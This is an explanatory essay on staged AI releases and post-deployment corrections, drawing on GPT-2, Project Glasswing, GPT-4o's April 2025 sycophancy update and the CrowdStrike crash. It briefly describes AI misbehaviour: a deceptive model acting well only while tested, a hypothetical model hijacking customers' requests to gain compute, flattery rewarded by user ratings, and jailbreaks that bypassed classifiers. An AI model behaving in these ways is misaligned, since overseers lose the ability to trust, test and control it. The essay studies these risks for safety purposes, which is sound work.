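In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot missile defense system failed to intercept it. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), Army investigators traced the failure to a timing error in software designed by the contractor Raytheon. The longer the computer ran without a restart, the less precisely it tracked incoming missiles. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they did not prioritize the upgrade because they doubted that operators would leave the computer running for so long.

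A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, and people install it quickly only if they think the fault is urgent. In the Dhahran case, that judgment relied on a wrong guess about how soldiers used the machine. The operators could also apparently have restored the computer's accuracy simply by restarting it, provided they knew how often to do so.

Ding does not consider this a normal accident, because the specialists understood the cause and had a fix. Ding denies that a better culture or structure in the Army would have prevented it, and blames the distance between the soldiers and the contractor. The US military usually buys software by the "waterfall" method, in which designers settle the requirements first and soldiers try the product only near the end, when changes cost too much. The psychologist John Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing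 on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding wants developers to work in short cycles and involve users from the start.

Ding may dismiss culture too quickly. An organization preoccupied with failure should catch a known error that is left unfixed because nobody expects it to matter. The relevant habits were those of the specialists who ranked the upgrade's priority, and a healthy culture among the soldiers would not have changed them. Ding and Dietterich also draw different lessons from the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Ding traces the disaster to how the military developed the ship's software. Dietterich cites a report that the Navy later adopted high reliability practices on cruisers of the same type. The two accounts are compatible, because a well-trained crew can compensate for some software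 flaws without fixing them.

Perrow would probably agree that Dhahran was not a normal accident, so the case does not refute normal accident theory. Ding's explanation also depends more on structural causes than Ding acknowledges. Established contractors profit from waterfall contracts and use their ties to politicians and officials to keep those contracts. Perrow accused cultural explanations of overlooking this kind of power.

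A structural remedy was also conceivable. Kroll and colleagues quote a safety principle from 1915 that if a worker's action is essential to safety, the machine should not continue until the worker has done it. A Patriot could have required a restart after a set number of hours, though a forced restart during an attack would also have been dangerous.

Hosting removes the wait for users to install a patch, but the provider still has to decide that the fault deserves attention this week.

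### Changing what people do

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins thinks companies should manage such decisions directly. In *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, he argues that campaigns to change how workers think and feel usually disappoint, whereas leaders can control what people do. For example, when few drivers wore seatbelts, those who did looked fussy, and statistics persuaded hardly anyone. After many countries made seatbelts compulsory, people complied to avoid fines, and most eventually came to think that wearing one was sensible.

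Hopkins distrusts attitudes because people learn mainly from experience, and almost nobody has experienced a major disaster. An oil crew that has always used one barrier in a well without an accident, when the rules call for two or three, will conclude that one is enough. His remedy is to count the events that come before a disaster. Air traffic controllers record every time two planes come closer than the required distance, even if they are still more than a mile apart. At BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which blew out in 2010, drillers had briefly lost control a month earlier and taken about half an hour to notice. Hopkins wants companies to track how many such events occur and how long it takes to recognize them.

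Someone also needs the power to act on the numbers. Before the blowout, BP's safety experts answered to commercial managers who tended to put production first. Afterwards, BP had them report directly to top management. Hopkins would also change bonuses, which mostly reward speed and output. An AI company following this advice might track how often managers cut staged releases short and how many hours pass between the first complaints about an update and its rollback.

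Hopkins's examples are stronger for everyday injuries than for disasters. Drillers once treated a missing finger as a badge of honor and no longer do, but Hopkins says the offshore industry has hardly begun to deal with major accidents. The best example of success is air traffic control, which is loosely coupled. Hopkins is also less hostile to culture than the title suggests. The essay praises controllers for remembering the 2002 midair collision over Überlingen, Germany, whenever something similar begins to happen, even though what people think is not supposed to matter. The whole program also depends on a chief executive who is "really concerned."

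The obvious objection from Perrow's side is that safety culture, like a seatbelt law, depends on people complying, while engineering controls, like airbags, also protect the careless. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* raises a different problem: organizations can follow every procedure and still drift toward disaster. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX to compensate for the effect of larger engines on the plane's handling. The company gradually gave this software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and an assessment found each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data then led the software to push the noses of two airliners down until they crashed. The software fix was itself the hazard, and complete paperwork did not prevent the crashes. The paper calls for safety staff who can delay a launch without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship.

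Some software companies already bind themselves in a similar way. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its main tool is the error budget, an amount of failure that a company agrees in advance to tolerate. When a service has used up its budget, the accepted response is to delay new features. Leaders can often override the rule, but the engineers' culture deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards. The standard textbook claims that the budget removes the politics from arguments between reliability engineers and product developers. Kroll and colleagues think the politics only moves earlier, to when leaders decide whether to commit themselves.

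Leaders have a business reason to make that commitment, since outages and lost data damage the company's reputation. Where the harm falls on outsiders and the company has no such interest, Kroll and colleagues expect that leaders will need regulation or other outside pressure to make the commitment.

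## The case for releasing in stages and correcting as problems appear

Nuclear engineers know that the fuel is dangerous before a plant opens, but companies that build AI models often assume that nobody can list what a general-purpose model can do, or what people will do with it, until many people have used it. They therefore favor iterative deployment, in which they give a new model to a few people, fix the problems they see and then widen access. Real use should reveal problems that testing missed while access is still narrow enough for the company to correct them easily. Widening access gradually also gives everyone outside the company time to prepare.

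A narrow release limits the damage regardless of anyone's attitude to safety, but the company learns from it only if someone is monitoring it and has the power to stop the next stage.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent paragraphs of English, was an early example of staged release. OpenAI feared misuse, so it held back the full model at first and released four versions of increasing size over nine months. The first, in February 2019, had 124 million parameters, or weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps left time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI also hoped to give society time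 to adapt.

Between stages, OpenAI watched how people used the released versions and looked for signs that anyone was preparing to misuse them. By August, it had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the unreleased full model. Cornell University examined how easily the model's text convinced people, and the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect its output.

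Some of the findings affected OpenAI's decisions. In one group of readers tested by Cornell, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped choose the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious. By November, Cornell had scored the credibility of three versions out of ten: 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the version before it.

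Other results were less reassuring. Middlebury's researchers showed they could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9%. Still, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far," and released the model.

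The lack of misuse is hard to interpret, because staging may have prevented misuse or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough to need staging. MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who applauded the gradual process but doubted that it deserved so much fanfare. Other groups had released larger models by November, so holding back the final version would have done little to prevent misuse. OpenAI completed the staged release so that later developers would have an example to work from. Jack Clark, then its policy director, argued that the field had no history of handling high-stakes research and needed to start creating one.

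The staged release of GPT-2 tested only part of the case for iterative deployment. OpenAI published the model's weights at each stage, so it could learn from one stage and cancel the next, but it could not take back a version it had already released.

### Degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from least to most open: fully closed, released gradually, hosted on a website, available to other software through an API, downloadable, and fully open, with the training data and code also public. Openness makes outside audits and research easier but makes control harder. A developer can also limit most kinds of access to people it has approved. This works better for a hosted model, where the developer can revoke access, than for a downloaded one, which approved users can share with others.

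Gradual release differs from the other five levels on this scale because it describes movement along the scale rather than a position on it. In 2022 Stability AI began a gradual release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by hosting the model first and planning to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman thinks substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years, so the leak ended the hosted stage before anyone could learn much from it.

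The scale is still useful because it shifts the question from whether to release a model to how much access to give, and to whom. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a related idea, Shevlane's "structured access," in which people reach a model only through an interface its developer controls. The developer can then enforce rules, monitor use and cut people off, and it needs those same powers to correct a mistake after release.

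### Correcting a model after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out a plan for using these powers. The plan borrows heavily from how cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins, and it covers only models whose developer, or another company in the chain, controls access.

Supporters of staged release expect testing before release to miss some dangers. A general-purpose model has too many uses to test, and some faults appear only when it meets other software or a determined attacker. Some harms build up slowly. A deceptive model might recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Models can also become more capable after release, when users connect them to new tools.

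In one hypothetical scenario, a company with a long record of safe operation raises its hourly limit on customer prompts. The old limit kept interrupting people's home-made agents, which can now run long enough to be useful. Journalists later discover that opposition forces have used such agents to try to destabilize a small country's government. Perrow would call this an example of interactive complexity.

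The company in the scenario restores the limit, with exemptions for critical customers such as emergency services. Frequency limits are one of five kinds of correction:

| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block a person or group, or serve only an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap prompts per hour, the number of users, or the number of products built on the model |
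| Limits on capability | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can work with at once, stop customers from retraining it, restrict its autonomy |
| Limits on use | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut power to its servers, delete it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve |

The range of responses matters because a company whose only tool is an off switch will hesitate to use it. Closing one account has almost no downside, so a company can do it on suspicion. Rollback has no row of its own in the table. O'Brien and colleagues treat it mostly as a fallback to offer customers while the newer model is restricted.

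The work has four phases. In the first, preparation, a company works out how its model could contribute to a catastrophe and sets thresholds for acting. For example, evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen could trigger an emergency meeting. The company would then limit the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation. During preparation, the company also arranges fallbacks with customers and writes its right to restrict the model into their contracts.

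Preparation includes deciding who may act. O'Brien and colleagues leave the division of authority to each company, but they point to Toyota, where any worker on a production line can pull a cord to stop the line. Where people would be too slow, software should act alone. In 2012 a glitch in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm $440 million in less than an hour.

Monitoring and analysis means retesting the deployed model regularly, scanning requests and answers, and reading users' complaints and the news. Analysts then separate real incidents from false alarms. If the alarms go off too easily, staff stop taking them seriously.

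If the incident is real, the company moves to execution. It judges how serious the incident is, warns the government and any competitors whose models may share the fault, and contains the problem before repairing it. Containment can be as simple as disabling an account. If the user has already circulated the pathogen design, it is too late to contain that incident, but the company can still prevent other users from doing the same.

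During recovery, the company tests the repaired model, preferably with outsiders. It also compensates customers and finds out why its earlier checks missed the fault. Contracts that guarantee minimum uptime need an exception for emergencies, since otherwise the company is under pressure to bring a dangerous model back too soon.

Another hypothetical scenario combines the phases. Soon after one in the morning, a model starts giving irrelevant answers. When customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but essential users. By five, the night team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without further permission. The team later learns that the model itself was the hacker and had been taking over other customers' requests to gain computing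 power. Like a sailor who may abort a landing on an aircraft carrier, the team leader may act alone only to make the system safer. Because these cases are invented, they illustrate the plan but don't test it.

O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to resist pulling or restricting a model. Pulling a model breaks customers' products, which damages the company's reputation and may put it in breach of contract. Customers may move to a less cautious competitor and stay there. A restriction also seems less worthwhile if open-weight models will soon have the same dangerous ability. The resistance should grow as more products come to depend on each model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either.

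They suggest service credits for customers, clearer contracts, cooperation through industry bodies and possibly regulation. They also see a risk in the plan itself, because a company in a race may play down dangers before launch and count on corrections afterwards. Their companion paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), examined the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023. It found room for stronger commitments on monitoring, incident response and management practices that support a culture of risk management. Ee and O'Brien evidently did not expect the toolkit to work in a company unwilling to use it.

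### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic applied the approach to a model with much more dangerous skills than GPT-2. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access to the members of Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

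This stage was meant to give defenders a head start. Attackers would eventually get similar models, so the partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems first. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

The partners used the time well, at least for finding flaws. By May 22 they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

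Repairs were slower. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain them. The maintainers had patched 75. Counting flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance found confirmed patches for 97 of 1,596. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90 days before publication had barely begun and that some patches go unannounced, but acknowledged a bottleneck. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

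A slow repair is dangerous once a flaw is public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already public Windows flaw. A weeks-long head start therefore helps a company that can rewrite its own code immediately much more than it helps a volunteer project.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It wanted to protect industries that were mostly missing from the first group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed.

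### One model in two forms

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were ready. It released a new model in two forms with the same weights and prices. Everyone could use Fable 5, which falls back to Opus 4.8 when its classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards.

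Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch, so the safeguards may well have improved quickly. But outsiders could not check whether the company had met its own condition for the next stage or relaxed it. In a brief test before launch, the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. Other testers, including bug hunters who spent over 1,000 hours looking for one, found none.

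The split gave the public most of the new model's abilities while keeping the dangerous ones in a narrower stage. Fable 5 launched only nine weeks after Glasswing began, less than the 90 days that maintainers usually get. But the defenders' head start continues after launch as long as the classifiers work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin," a band of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should still be within this band and gain little. Anthropic made the band wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and planned to narrow it with experience. It reported at launch that the safeguards took over in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find harmless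 requests that the classifiers had blocked by mistake.

Anthropic has since loosened some safeguards and tightened others. Its rewritten biology classifier let many more questions through. In cybersecurity, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, and their report led to the suspension of both models in June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. A company can correct a hosted model this way in a few weeks, but some corrections make the model less useful.

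Some of the stages were unrelated to safety. Anthropic expected more demand for Fable 5 than its computers could meet, so it included the model in subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge extra after that until capacity grew. Anyone judging a staged release needs to know what the company is waiting for, because a company can't learn about risk from a shortage of chips.

Releasing a model in two forms has become regular practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes the same arrangement. According to Axios, OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking capabilities only to vetted researchers, governments and companies.

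### Objections to learning in public

If real use reveals problems that testing cannot, then users are test subjects, and so are people who have never used the product. Glasswing's members chose to take part, but a bank customer whose account is emptied using a jailbroken model did not. O'Brien and colleagues accept much of this. They write that good safety engineering designs hazards out before it plans for accidents, and that prevention is the best cure. But they argue that some dangers will get through anyway, so a company needs a way to respond.

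Fable 5 supports them on this point. Despite extensive testing before launch, the US government learned of Amazon's bypass within three days of the release. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration. By that account, the safety margin worked and the harm to the public was small. That judgment comes mainly from the company that built the safeguards, though US Department of Commerce researchers also tested them and thought them extraordinarily strong. A more serious bypass might have harmed people before anyone reported it.

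Competition is a harder problem, because it can end a stage before anyone has learned from it. While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, Nvidia trained a version more than five times the size of the full model. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. The prospect of such releases is a reason to give defenders early access, but it also limits how long holding a model back can help. Anthropic also admitted that it had accepted overly broad biology safeguards to release Fable 5 sooner.

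Competitors sometimes show restraint. In 2019, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington both followed OpenAI's example and held back large models. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that companies could coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic now wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to every leading developer, which amounts to conceding that developers will stage releases voluntarily only as long as competition allows.

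Early access also favors organizations that are already powerful. Several of Glasswing's launch partners are among the richest companies in the world, and they could secure their products months before smaller competitors had the same tool. Anthropic responds that it chose organizations whose software many others rely on. For most of the members added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expects hundreds of thousands of organizations to need such tools eventually. The wide use of their software is a good reason to start with Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but a weaker reason to leave smaller defenders without a date for access. At the launch of Mythos 5, Anthropic had no clear timeline for making access wider.

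Anthropic's commercial interests are hard to separate from its safety reasons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the company limits help with AI research because it fears speeding up developers who lack comparable safeguards, but these limits also hinder its competitors.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021 that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets a model early. Testers might otherwise keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access. The concern applies to Glasswing, where Anthropic picked the members, pays for much of their usage and published the early figures on their success. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would go further and have regulators run the tiers of access. Either change would make it harder for a developer to favor friendly testers, but each new stage would have to wait for another body's decision.

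## Does a limited release reveal the failures that matter?

Each stage delays the full release of a model, and the delay is worthwhile only if the company learns something from it. Most of the experience with staged release comes from ordinary web software. Companies that run large websites change them constantly and have developed detailed methods for trying a change on a few users first.

### How a gradual rollout works

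Google's engineers call the first group to receive a change the canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the process, which has four steps:

1. Engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version. The rest stays on the old version and serves as a control group.
2. They compare the two groups on measures chosen beforehand, such as the share of requests that fail and the time each answer takes. Google suggests a dozen measures at most.
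3. They wait until the new version has handled enough varied requests to be representative. The wait should include busy hours, because some faults appear only under heavy load.
4. If the canary does clearly worse than the control group, they stop and go back. If the two groups look alike, they widen the canary and compare again.

A new server program might go to a few machines in one data center, then to the whole data center, then worldwide, according to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*. New features usually go to 1% to 10% of users first.

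Suppose a new version fails on 20% of requests. If everyone gets it at once, 20% of all requests fail. If only 5% of traffic goes to it, as a canary, 1% of all requests fail (0.05 × 0.20). An overall error rate of 1% could be mistaken for ordinary noise, so engineers have to compare the canary's 20% error rate with the control group's, which is close to zero.

Google advises against comparing this week with last week, since people use a service differently on weekends. It also advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping trials make each other's results harder to interpret. Anthropic had this problem with three harmful changes to Claude Code, which reached different slices of traffic on different schedules and together looked like a vague general decline. At first Anthropic could hardly tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

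One of those changes, the instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in quality. A control group can reveal a drop of that size if software can score the work. With about 4,000 tasks in each group, a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67% would usually show up.

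According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those users would notice. This is a company's estimate about its own product, and navigation software tends to fail visibly. But a chatbot's answer can arrive on time, with no error code, and still be false or dangerous.

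### How many users a stage needs

If each user has a probability p of encountering a certain failure during the stage, the chance that at least one of n users encounters it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a stage covering 1% of them would have included 5 million. For a failure that harms one user in a million, the chance that at least one of those 5 million would encounter it is about 99%.

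This is the chance that the harm happens to someone, but the company also has to hear about it. If people notice and report only one case in a hundred, the probability of a reported case is one in 100 million per user, and the chance that the company hears about any case falls to about 5%. The table gives the chance of at least one reported case in a stage of 5 million users.

| Harm strikes one user in | Every case reported | 1% of cases reported | Cases expected among 500 million users |
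|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99% | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 99% | 5% | 500 |
| 100 million | 5% | 0.05% | 5 |

A release stage with no reported harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If none of 5 million users reports a particular harm, and every case would have been reported, the company can be 95% confident only that the harm affects fewer than about 0.6 users in a million. A full release to 500 million users could still produce about 300 cases, or 30,000 if people report only 1% of cases.

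Low reporting is a realistic assumption for AI models. Users who receive a confident wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong. Willison quotes Anthropic as explaining that its tests missed the serving bugs of 2025 partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also made the problems harder to investigate.

Even with perfect reporting, a limited release can miss a small increase in harms that also happen without the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, write that OpenAI examined a sample of conversations after August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. In a group of 5 million, that is 3,500 people, and chance alone would typically move the count up or down by about 60. If a new version pushed one more person in a million into a crisis,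 it would add five cases, too few to detect against that variation. A clearly detectable increase would be roughly 120 cases, or one user in 40,000. Crashes are much easier to attribute to a new version because a working program hardly ever crashes.

The formula also assumes that users in the stage resemble those who come later. The calculation still works when users differ from one another, as long as the company picks them at random. But companies often start with their own staff, paying customers or volunteers, who may be less vulnerable than the general public or better at spotting errors.

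### Slow harms and patient attackers

Adding users cannot make up for a stage that is too short. A two-week stage will not reveal a harm that develops only after six weeks of daily use. For software that runs long jobs, such as video encoding, Google recommends that the trial last at least as long as a single job. By the same reasoning, a trial of a chatbot that people confide in might have to last for months.

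Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who used ChatGPT for many hours a day in the spring and summer of 2025, some of whom stayed under its influence for weeks or months. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The reports do not establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. A longer limited release would have helped little without a search of conversations for signs of distress, which OpenAI had not yet begun. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time.

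Deliberate misuse is also hard to observe in a small group. Suppose ten of 500 million users would use a model for a serious attack. A random 1% of users would include at least one of the ten only about 10% of the time. An attacker who did get early access would have no reason to complain about a helpful answer, and could wait for the general release before misusing the model.

Restricting the early stage to vetted organizations, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, keeps most attackers out. This protects the public during that stage, but the company learns little about what attackers will try later. To find out, it has to rely on people it asks to attack the model, and they can miss things, as they missed Amazon's way around Fable 5's safeguards.

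### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery was neither rare nor slow to appear in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and OpenAI's limited trial still failed to stop it.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This interaction is a mild example of what Perrow called interactive complexity.

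The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. The offline tests, which engineers run before any user sees the model, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which compares a small number of people given the new version with everyone else. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that became the update, known internally as HH, stood out among several candidates. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

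The dissent came from people who had talked to the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and that it opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, managers gave more weight to the favorable numbers.

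None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The fault became obvious soon after the launch:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday, April 25:** The rollout was complete. Users began to complain of absurd flattery. ChatGPT told one person, who had asked as a joke, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential.
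- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap.
- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI began a rollback, which took about a day.

The update was live at full scale for about four days, though the stopgap probably reduced the fault's effects in the last day or two. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of users for those four days, total exposure would have been one hundredth as large, about the same as one hour at full scale. Fewer users might have taken longer to bring the fault to OpenAI's attention. But even if that had taken 40 days, exposure would have been only a tenth of what it was.

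This is a strong argument for holding updates at a small share of users for longer, but it assumes that OpenAI would have recognized the fault at 1%. The A/B test was already a limited release, and its result favored launching. It measured approval through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can raise. A larger or longer trial with the same measures would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

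The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, supports this reading. It had come out in late March and served all users for about a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, including GG, had been too sycophantic. In March he had also received a stream of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. So OpenAI had run GG at full scale for a month, with some warning signs, without coming to treat flattery as a reason to withdraw a version.

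But the public recognized the problem in HH within a weekend, and some of those critics would surely have been among a random 5 million users. Part of the difference may be that people in an A/B test usually don't know they have a different version, while after the full release everyone had the same one and could compare examples in public. A 1% stage might well have worked if OpenAI had told the users about it and had staff read their comments. OpenAI has since planned a similar step before some launches, an optional "alpha" phase in which users can give direct feedback. It has also promised to block launches over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good.

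A small release stage would have revealed the fault only if someone had measured flattery or managers had taken the testers' unease seriously. On that point, the case supports the researchers who say that engineering controls depend on the organization.

### The CrowdStrike crash

Almost any test group would have exposed the fault in the update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

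CrowdStrike's program watches each computer for signs of an attack, and the company frequently sends it new detection rules. The rules of July 19 made the program look for a 21st piece of data that it had not been given, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a "confluence" of faults: the definition of the rules called for 21 items but the program supplied only 20, the program did not check whether an item existed before reading it, and the software that validated new rules was written as if all 21 were there. Four earlier sets of rules had worked normally because they, like the earlier tests, accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it.

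Perrow's theory is about small faults that combine unexpectedly, and a staged release can expose a combination that no one foresaw. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program this way, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that detection rules skipped these stages. The company regarded these rules as configuration data, separate from the program's code, and designed them to respond quickly to new threats.

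A very small first stage would have been enough to reveal the failure. Even if only one computer in ten had crashed, a group of 50 would have had a 99.5% chance of including at least one crash. CrowdStrike could have noticed the crashes without waiting for complaints, since it can see how many of its customers' machines are online. If it had sent the rules to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed. Releasing them first on its own computers might have spared customers entirely.

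A quick rollback is a poor substitute for a staged release when the fault disables the machines that need the correction. CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but this helped only computers that had not yet received them. GeekWire reported that repairing the others meant starting each machine in safe mode and deleting the faulty file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that an automated method followed on July 22, and that about 99% of the usual number of machines were online again by July 29, ten days after the crash.

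CrowdStrike now sends new rules to successively larger groups, waits after each step, and lets customers decide when to accept them. This delays protection against new attacks. AI companies face a similar temptation to skip these steps for system prompts and classifiers, which are easy to regard as mere settings. A change to a system prompt can be as small as Anthropic's two-sentence instruction to keep answers short. But in Google's experience, new programs and changes to settings trigger most incidents.

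### What a stage can detect

The usefulness of a small stage depends on the kind of failure:

| Failure | Example | Will a small stage reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Common and obvious | The CrowdStrike crash | Yes, often within minutes |
| Common but slight | Claude Code's worse programming | Yes, with a control group and a way to score the work |
| Common and popular with users | GPT-4o's flattery | Only if someone measures it or listens to critics |
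| Rare and severe | A harm to one user in a million | Only if the stage is large and most cases are reported |
| Slow | Growing dependence on a chatbot | Only if the stage outlasts the harm |
| Deliberate | An attack planned with a model's help | Rarely, because attackers can wait |

The lower rows contain most of the harms that people fear from advanced AI. A limited release can still expose fewer people to these harms, but a company that sees none of them in a small group should not conclude that the model is safe.

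### Data that would settle the rest

Companies could learn how many cases of a given harm go unreported by searching a random sample of conversations for it and comparing the result with the number of complaints. OpenAI's search for signs of psychosis and mania provides the sample result. With both figures, a company could replace the 1% guess in the arithmetic above with a measurement and work out how large its next release stage needs to be.

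Some failures can be measured before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations this way, and its estimates of how often models would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The models labeled the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as they did real ones, so they are unlikely to have behaved better because they recognized a test.

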